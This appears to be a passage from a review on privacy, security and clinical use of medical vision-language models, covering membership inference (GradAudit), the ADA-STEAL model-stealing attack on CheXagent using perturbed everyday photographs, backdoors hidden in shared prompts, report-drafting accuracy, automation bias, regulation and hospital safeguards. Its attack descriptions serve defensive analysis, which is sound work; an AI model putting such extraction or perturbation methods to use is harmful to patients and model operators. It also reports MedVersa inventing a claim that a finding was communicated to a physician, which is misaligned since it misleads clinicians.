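A generative model may also repeat its training text. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks for a sample triage note about a woman in her thirties and the model returns something close to a real patient's note. Repetition isn't always a leak, since thousands of radiology reports describe clear lungs in the same words. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore separates text that reveals something about a patient from shared boilerplate.

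### How membership inference works

A model usually fits its training items a little better than similar items it hasn't seen. In a contrastive model, training raises the similarity between an image and its caption, so an unusually high similarity is a clue that the pair was in the training data.

Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, calculated how quickly this clue fades as datasets grow. With N training pairs and T passes through them, the average gap in similarity between training pairs and new ones is at most

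$$\Delta \le C\,\frac{T}{N}$$

where C depends on the encoders and the training settings. The gap shrinks because each pair has less influence on the parameters when there are more of them. Gomez trained three CLIP models on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million web pairs. The AUC of an attack based on similarity fell from 94% to 51%, almost chance.

BiomedCLIP trained on 13.9 million pairs, compared with 4 million for Gomez's models, and used the same image encoder and number of passes. The AUC for telling its training pairs from unseen ones would be about 67%, compared with 94% for Gomez's models. This estimate assumes that similarities are normally distributed and that the gap in average similarity between training and unseen pairs is inversely proportional to the number of training pairs. It is also rough because medical figures differ from web images. PMC-CLIP trained on far fewer pairs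 and could be more exposed, but none of these studies tested it.

Fine-tuning data should be easier to detect because a fine-tuning set is usually much smaller and the model trains on it last. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that later training can also make a model forget its earlier data.

### GradAudit

*Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents GradAudit, a method that looks inside a model for signs that it was trained on particular items. GradAudit calculates a gradient for each item, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that item better. These gradients tend to point in more similar directions for training items than for other items, because training has already adjusted the parameters to the training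 items.

GradAudit needs some items already known to be in or out of the training data. It averages the gradients of the known training items and keeps the set M of parameter groups in which the two kinds of item differ most. The score for a new item x is its average cosine similarity to the known training items:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k\in M}\cos\left(g_k(x),\,\bar g_k\right)$$

Here g is the new item's gradient in group k, and ḡ is the average for the known training items. Each test used 1,000 training items and 1,000 others.

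| Model | Source of "non-training" items | AUC, GradAudit | AUC, best other method | Training items found at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | ROCO | 66.5% | 60.9% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-Med | ROCO | 66.1% | 63.9% | 13.5% |
| PubMedCLIP | Same dataset as the training items | 81.0% | 61.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B), fine-tuned on medical data | Same dataset as the training items | 80.1% | 77.8% | 14.5% |

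At a 5% false alarm rate, GradAudit wrongly flagged 50 of the 1,000 non-training items. It found 238 of 1,000 training items for BiomedCLIP and 135 of 1,000 for LLaVA-Med. Random guessing would have found 50 for each model.

A flag was therefore right 83% of the time for BiomedCLIP and 73% for LLaVA-Med, but only because half the items came from the training data. If 1% of the items had come from BiomedCLIP's training data, fewer than one flag in 20 would have been right.

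The Qwen2-VL test is closest to a hospital's situation, because the model was fine-tuned on only 1,000 medical examples. At the same false alarm rate, GradAudit found only ten more items than it did with LLaVA-Med, although the AUC was much higher (80.1% compared with 66.1%). The higher AUC therefore offers little help to an attacker who wants to be fairly sure about a particular patient. Larger models may be more exposed, as the AUC rose to 87.8% for a version with 7 billion parameters.

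### Problems with the ROCO comparison

Most of the "non-training" images for BiomedCLIP were probably in its training data. ROCO comes from PubMed Central, and Zhu and colleagues cite the updated edition, ROCOv2, which Rückert and colleagues built from articles added up to 27 October 2022. BiomedCLIP's dataset, PMC-15M, includes nearly every figure from the articles available on 15 June 2022, and about nine-tenths of its figure-caption pairs were used for training. Apart from the pairs held back for testing, only images added after 15 June are likely to be new to BiomedCLIP.

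If both groups consist mostly of training items, a true membership test should score close to 50%, so the 66.5% must come largely from other differences between the groups. Image type is an obvious candidate. Zhu and colleagues call the training items PMC-OA but took them from LLaVA-Med's published data, which includes microscope slides and photographs of tissue, while ROCOv2 contains only radiology images.

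Overlap is a smaller problem for LLaVA-Med, whose 600,000 image-caption pairs are only about 4% of PMC-15M. But the datasets still differ, and such differences can produce very high scores. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025) reports that a classifier using only visual features could separate training images from non-training images in existing benchmarks with an AUC of 94.9%. Gomez found that published attacks on CLIP, some of them nearly perfect in earlier tests, dropped to about 51% when the training and non-training images came from the same collection. His own gradient-based attack did better, so the general approach may still work.

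The other two rows of the table are stronger evidence because, in each, both groups came from the same dataset. The Qwen2-VL result is the most reliable, since Zhu and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves and chose both groups at random. The PubMedCLIP result is less certain because that model was trained on the original ROCO, and ROCOv2 divides its images into new training and test sets. If the researchers used the new split, some labels would be wrong.

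A useful check would be to run GradAudit on a model that can't have seen the data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, ran this check on four other detection methods. Two of them gave the same warning signs for BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no plausible exposure to the medical questions. The researchers also inspected 20 SLAKE images that had very close matches in a later version of PMC-OA. At least 19 of the matches showed different patients, so even a close resemblance is poor evidence that a model trained on a given scan.

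GradAudit also estimated that 91.3% of 810 captioned images from Studio Ghibli's animated films had been in LLaVA-Med's training data, an odd result for a medical model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Med inherited them from the web data behind LLaVA. But they had no image-caption pairs known to be absent from the training data, so they compared each correct caption with a mismatched one. A model can fit the correct caption better simply because it describes the image, even if the model never saw the pair in training.

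### Auditors and attackers

GradAudit requires the model's parameters and some confirmed training items. A hospital's auditors can get both, as can a regulator or court with the power to demand them. An outsider normally has neither for a private model. But if the hospital publishes its fine-tuned model, an attacker has the parameters and needs only the confirmed items. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that related techniques could extract sensitive information.

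GradAudit is more useful to an auditor checking whether a model was trained on a set of scans than to an attacker checking a single scan. Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a model on 1,000 of its scans. At the error rates reported for BiomedCLIP, GradAudit would flag about 50 scans if the company had used none and about 238 if it had used them all. That difference is far too large to be chance, though any single flag might be wrong. The hospital would first have to measure the false alarm rate on similar scans that the company can't have used, such as ones taken after the model's release.

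Small changes to the training images don't hide them. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on compressed, blurred or noisy copies, GradAudit still recognised the originals with an AUC of at least 79%. Such changes therefore wouldn't protect a hospital's patients or easily conceal a company's misuse of images.

Keeping the parameters private prevents GradAudit but not every other attack. Li, Wu and colleagues used only the probabilities in a model's output and reported an AUC of 81.5% for images on GPT-4. Their benchmark has the same weakness as the ROCO comparison, because its non-training photographs were either newer than the models or made by AI. A hospital can reduce the risk by returning answers without probabilities. Removing repeated scans and reports before fine-tuning should also help, since models tend to memorise duplicates.

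### Copying a model through its answers

In model stealing, an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. LLaVA-Med is public, so there is no reason to steal it, but a private version or a commercial reporting system could be a target.

In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called ADA-STEAL on CheXagent, a chest X-ray model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker could send the model images and read its reports, but had no access to its parameters or training data. The attacker also had no medical images, only small everyday photographs.

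Ordinary photographs work poorly for copying CheXagent, because it responds to them with short, repetitive reports that seldom mention disease. ADA-STEAL first trains a rough copy on those reports. A separate language model then writes more varied descriptions of chest findings, and ADA-STEAL computes adversarial perturbations to the photographs that push the rough copy's output towards those descriptions. Some of these perturbations also affect CheXagent, which reported an enlarged heart and low lung volumes when given an altered photograph of a mushroom. ADA-STEAL then trains the copy on CheXagent's new reports. The attack used 1,500 queries in total.

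The table shows RadGraph scores, which measure how well a generated report's findings, and the relations between them, match those in a radiologist's report. The copy started as Idefics, a general-purpose model.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent, the target | 20.7 | 26.1 |
| Idefics, before the attack | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Idefics, trained on reports about unaltered photographs | 12.5 | 14.0 |
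| Idefics, after ADA-STEAL | 15.6 | 19.4 |

The copy reached about three-quarters of CheXagent's score, and most of the gain came from the simpler method with unaltered photographs. A second copy scored higher, at 18.7 and 25.8, but it started from CheXagent with only the language model replaced, so it seems to have kept CheXagent's medically trained image encoder. Someone attacking a private model wouldn't have that encoder.

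These scores don't show that the copy reads X-rays three-quarters as well as CheXagent, because a model could score points by learning the phrases about normal hearts and lungs that many reports share. The results don't include a comparison with one standard normal report repeated for every patient, which would show how much this matters. Style also seems easier to copy than medical content. When Shen and colleagues attacked a weaker model, Med-Flamingo, the copy beat it on general wording (17.2 against 12.8) but got less than half its RadGraph score (1.2 against 2.7).

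An attacker can inspect the parameters of even a rough copy and use it to prepare transfer attacks on the original model. The copy doesn't include the original's training scans, but if the original repeats private text in its reports, the copy could learn that text too.

Shen and colleagues tested no defences. Existing defences usually add noise to a classifier's probabilities while leaving its top answer unchanged, which doesn't work well for written reports that have to be accurate. An operator could instead reject images that aren't X-rays, and limit and monitor the number of queries from each account. Rejecting other images would make it harder to copy a model using everyday photographs, but it wouldn't stop someone who has public X-rays. Query limits would have to be strict, because a hospital with 300 X-rays a day would send 1,500 queries in five days of normal use.

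### Public images in place of private ones

BiomedCLIP can also help protect privacy. A hospital that isn't allowed to send scans to an outside model such as GPT-4 could run BiomedCLIP on its own computers to find the most similar published image, then send that instead. It would use the model's answer about that image in place of one about the patient.

The comparison of 980 Providence chest X-rays with published ones, described earlier, tested this idea. Zhang and colleagues first narrowed PMC-15M to 10,000 chest X-rays whose captions fitted them well. They reported a recall of 95.04% for atelectasis and 88.80% for lung opacity, but a weak result for enlarged hearts.

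Among patients with a finding, recall is the share whose match also had it, so it doesn't count false alarms. If every public caption had mentioned atelectasis, recall for that finding would have been 100%. The experiment also skipped the step the method was designed for, in which an outside model interprets a public image. The outside program it used, CheXbert, only extracted findings from the text of the captions and reports.

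The test measured how useful the substitutes were, but not how much someone could learn about the patients from them. A substitute is useful only if it shares the patient's findings, so a closer match lets the outside company infer more about the patient's condition, although it may not know who the patient is.

A substitute chosen from 10,000 images conveys at most about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000). That is far too little to reconstruct an X-ray, but it could be enough to distinguish one patient from thousands of others, and several scans of the same patient would reveal more. Someone who already had a patient's X-ray could also run the public BiomedCLIP on it, see which image it selects, and check whether the hospital had sent that image. This would be a form of membership inference against the hospital's queries, though a match wouldn't be proof, since different patients can share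 a substitute.

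## Clinical use, regulation and safeguards

By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med are research releases, and their documentation does not suggest that they are ready for clinical use.

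### Licences and intended uses

| Model | Licence | Developers' stated use |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | MIT | None in the code repository |
| BiomedCLIP | MIT | Research only, no deployed use |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | Apache 2.0 | Research only, no clinical care or clinical decisions |

Lin and colleagues released PMC-CLIP under the MIT licence, and LazySlide's documentation lists the same licence for BiomedCLIP. Both MIT and Apache 2.0 allow commercial use, but a licence only gives the copyright holder's permission. It doesn't show that a model works or replace a regulator's approval.

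LLaVA-Med's terms are also more restrictive than the Apache licence on its v1.5 model files. In their code repository, Li and colleagues limit the training data to non-commercial use and prohibit clinical use of any model trained on it. A hospital that checked only the model files' licence could miss these restrictions. Microsoft states in the model card that v1.5 is unsuitable for any clinical setting because it was tested on only a narrow set of benchmark tasks.

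None of the clinical products discussed below is documented as using PMC-CLIP, BiomedCLIP or LLaVA-Med. The medical AI company Harrison.ai cites BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med as earlier research in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. A more typical documented use is at the University of Massachusetts, which keeps a copy of BiomedCLIP on a shared computing cluster (UMass Unity's *Biomed Clip*). Companies rarely publish everything their software contains, so undocumented use is possible.

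Even models sold to hospitals can come with similar warnings. Microsoft offers a paid model that drafts chest X-ray reports, but says its imaging models are not meant for clinical use as they are. The customer has to check the output and obtain any required approvals.

### Draft reports for emergency patients

The best clinical evidence on generative models comes from software that drafts radiology reports. One example is MedVersa, an openly available Harvard University model that handles many imaging tasks. Its developers reported that its drafts were at least as good as human reports for 95% of normal studies but for only 71% of studies overall, so the model must have done worse on abnormal ones. They also reported that radiologists using it wrote reports faster and with fewer discrepancies.

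An independent test by Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, was less favourable. It used chest X-rays from 478 patients who came to a South Korean emergency department with fever or breathing problems. Five models each drafted a report on every X-ray. Three chest radiologists rated these drafts and the hospital's original report without being told which was which.

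| Source of report | Reports with an unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Reports usable with minor edits or none | Reports with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

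MedVersa had almost twice the radiologists' rate of serious misses. The cases were difficult, since two-thirds of the patients had an abnormal X-ray and all needed a CT scan the same day. The models also did not have the patients' histories or earlier images.

AIRead, the only closed model in the test, did better than the hospital's own reports. But its maker, Soombit.ai, is among the authors' affiliations, so another team should repeat the test. The human comparison was also not especially demanding, because residents (doctors still training in radiology) wrote most of the reports before March 2024. The raters may often have guessed a report's source from its length, since the median radiologist's report had five words and the median MedGemma report had 275.

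The hallucination column understates how often the models fabricated information, because Lim and colleagues counted only information that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier image. When MedVersa reported a collapsed lung that a 35-year-old man didn't have, they classed this as a detection error. In another patient, MedVersa correctly described a collapsed lung but added a false statement about communication with a physician. That could be more dangerous than a wrong measurement, because a colleague might assume that someone had already reported the finding.

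How well AI reports compare with clinicians' reports also depends on the images. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which raters found the AI reports equal to or better than the clinicians' for 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another.

### Does AI save radiologists time?

A finished draft can save typing even if the radiologist still reads the whole image. The largest test in normal practice was at Northwestern Medicine, where a generative model drafted X-ray reports across 11 hospitals for five months in 2024. The study covered nearly 24,000 reports, according to Northwestern University's *New AI transforms radiology with speed accuracy never seen before* (2025). Physics World reports that average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds.

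The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Radiologists later corrected 17 reports written with the model and 16 written without it. Such corrections affected only about one report in 700, and the count excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, such as a missed nodule. The researchers also had a second radiologist review some of the reports, which is a better check, and concluded that accuracy hadn't suffered. But this was a cohort study, not a randomised trial, so the two groups of reports may have differed in other ways.

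Time savings from AI tend to be larger in small studies. Five radiologists took 19.8 seconds per chest X-ray with AI drafts and 34.2 seconds without them (Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*). With the drafts, their reports were also better and they detected some findings more often. For CT scans, radiologists' self-reported times averaged 13 minutes with AI and 26 without (*NV-Reason-CT*, 2026).

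AI-drafted reports can reduce median reporting time while slowing some radiologists. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists worked on 20 cases with simulated AI drafts. Median time fell by 24%, but one radiologist took longer on average with the drafts than without them. The difference in serious errors was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

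Most developers of these systems rely on a radiologist to correct the draft report. This works only if the radiologist disagrees with the software when it is wrong, and experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that many don't.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest of these studies, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

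| Experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A very experienced reader would therefore get five or six of those 12 mammograms right, compared with about ten if the suggestions had been correct. Some of the gap could exist because correct suggestions helped, but the two columns would have been about equal if the radiologists had ignored the advice.

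Experience may protect readers better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain-vessel scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable only 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without AI. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed smaller effects on the very experienced readers.

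General warnings don't seem to stop clinicians from relying too much on AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

These experiments used ratings, marks or short advice, not fluent draft reports. A well-written paragraph might be more persuasive than a number, but the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* didn't test this directly. Errors in a paragraph could also be easier to catch, because the reader has more statements to compare with the image.

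Radiologists' trust in AI-drafted reports may grow with use. Five radiologists used an AI model to draft reports on 756 chest X-rays, and the share of drafts they approved without changes increased considerably during the study (Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*). The researchers suggested growing confidence as the reason. Greater confidence would be welcome if the radiologists had learned when the model was reliable, but the approval rate would also rise if they had started checking the drafts less carefully.

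### What regulators have authorised

As of late June 2026, the FDA had not authorised any tool that drafts radiology reports from images, according to *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026). Some US radiology practices were already using such tools in research studies approved by ethics boards.

Several companies have received an FDA breakthrough designation, which gives them more frequent contact with the agency and priority review, but not permission to sell the product. Cognita's chest X-ray model received one in March (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc's First Read followed in June, for four life-threatening findings, and Harrison.ai's drafting software in November. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026),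 describes the software as investigational and says that only 16% of breakthrough devices have reached the market.

The FDA has cleared narrower products built on similar technology. In September 2026 it cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which marks four categories of suspected abnormality (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The product uses a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks. This one was trained on chest X-rays, and the announcement doesn't describe it as a vision-language model. European customers already use the same underlying model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

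Report drafting is harder to validate because a draft can mention thousands of findings. Suppose a model checks for just 100 findings and correctly rules out each absent one 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it reports at least one false finding in a healthy patient is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A detector for one disease could be useful at 99% accuracy, but a drafting tool that checks for many findings with the same error rate would force radiologists to delete something from most normal reports. Even at 99.9% per finding, the chance of a false finding in a normal report is still about 10%. Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing every possible finding separately would be "infeasible".

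In Europe, the company Vara received a certificate in September 2026 that allows its software to report normal breast screening examinations in 32 countries without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Blake doesn't describe the software as a vision-language model, but the certificate shows that authorisation doesn't always require human review. If an attack made a cancer look normal to such a system, there might be no later check to catch the error.

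### Device, security and privacy law

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends largely on what its developer intends it to do. This is one reason "research use only" matters, since the same model files become part of a device if a company sells them for diagnosis. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. The FDA's January 2026 guidance left that rule in place, as an expert explains in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The guidance may help text-only tools, such as one that proposes a summary of a radiologist's written findings. A product that used LLaVA-Med to analyse the X-ray itself would still be a device.

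Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security rules for devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates and give the FDA a list of the device's software components. The law doesn't mention model parameters, so buyers should ask separately whether a product contains a model such as BiomedCLIP's encoder, which the list might not show.

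In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment. Such software normally needs assessment by an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk, and its security requirements cover data poisoning, altered pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk duties to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the current text for the date that applies.

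Privacy law affects where a hospital can run a model. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital generally needs a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. Microsoft includes such a contract with its paid imaging models. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't need one, but has to secure the system itself. EU law also gives health data special protection. Removing the patient's name may not be enough to make an X-ray anonymous under either law, because software can match two X-rays of the same person.

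### One X-ray's route through a hospital

A hospital that wants a vision-language model to draft reports on emergency chest X-rays could put a safeguard at each step, from installing the model to investigating mistakes. The clinical studies above tested only one of these safeguards, human review. Support for the others comes from laboratory experiments or from reasoning about how the failures happen.

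Before installing a model, hospital IT staff can calculate a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If the hash matches the one the developer published, the files haven't changed since release. This check detects a tampered copy, but not a backdoor in the original. The hospital also has to check any shared prompt, because an attacker can hide a backdoor there without changing the model files. Training the prompt in-house on trusted images avoids this risk.

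The hospital should then test the model on its own patients, because Lim and colleagues' results show that a model with good published scores can miss serious disease in an emergency department. The test needs enough patients with each important condition. If a model misses none of n cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, or about 1% after 300 collapsed lungs without a miss. If only one X-ray in 100 shows a collapsed lung, the hospital would need about 30,000 consecutive X-rays to find 300 cases, so it would probably have to search its archive for more cases. Local testing can reveal poor accuracy, bad calibration and differences between patient groups, but it is unlikely to expose a backdoor.

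A scanner can attach a digital signature to each image file. The model's software then checks the signature and rejects the image if anyone has altered it. Legitimate steps such as compression also alter the file, so each approved program has to add a new signature. An attacker who controls one of those programs can still get a changed image accepted. Signatures don't help when patients submit their own images, as in the insurance fraud that Shang and colleagues describe.

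Software can search the image for writing and show anything unexpected to staff. This could catch a false label or an old diagnosis, though it may miss faint or tiny text. To limit sycophancy, the hospital can withhold the doctor's opinion until the model has analysed the image.

The hospital also has to decide what the model's output may trigger. One cautious rule lets the model move an urgent X-ray up the reading queue but never down. An attacker who makes pneumonia look normal can then deny the patient priority but can't push that patient below the normal place in the queue. However, every false alarm delays someone else. In the Northwestern study, the model flagged some unexpected collapsed lungs (Morton, in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*), a benefit a hospital would want to keep. The model shouldn't file reports or order treatment on its own.

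A radiologist then reads the X-ray, preferably before opening the draft. Reading the image first gives the radiologist an opinion to compare with the model's, and should make them less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. It also reduces the time saved, but this may be tolerable, since the radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* described a careful initial review of each case and still reported halving their time. That test didn't establish whether the final reports were safe.

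Drafts can also help radiologists notice what they missed. In Harrison.ai's internal tests, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. This figure doesn't show how many of those abnormalities the radiologist would have accepted, or how many false findings the drafts also contained.

After the radiologist signs the report, the hospital should keep the image, the question, the model version, the draft and the final text. It can then notice a sudden change after an update, or an account that sends an unusual number of queries. It can also check whether radiologists are coming to trust the drafts too much, by taking a random sample of drafts they approved unchanged and having another radiologist read those X-rays without seeing the draft. If the second readers often disagree, the first ones are probably approving drafts too readily. The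 records contain patient data, so the hospital has to restrict access to them.

The last step is reporting errors that harmed a patient or could have done so. US device makers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products to the FDA, but a research model usually has no manufacturer with that duty. Incident counts also miss many incidents, because someone has to recognise each one and trace it to the software. This limits how reassuring it is that Harrison.ai reports no serious incidents in more than 16 million studies.

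Good records make it easier to investigate whether an attack caused a wrong diagnosis. Investigators can run the stored image through a fresh copy of the model from the original developer. If the fresh copy gives the right answer, someone may have altered the hospital's copy. Investigators can also resize the image slightly and run it again. If the diagnosis changes, the image may contain an adversarial perturbation, although resizing can also make some ordinary errors disappear.
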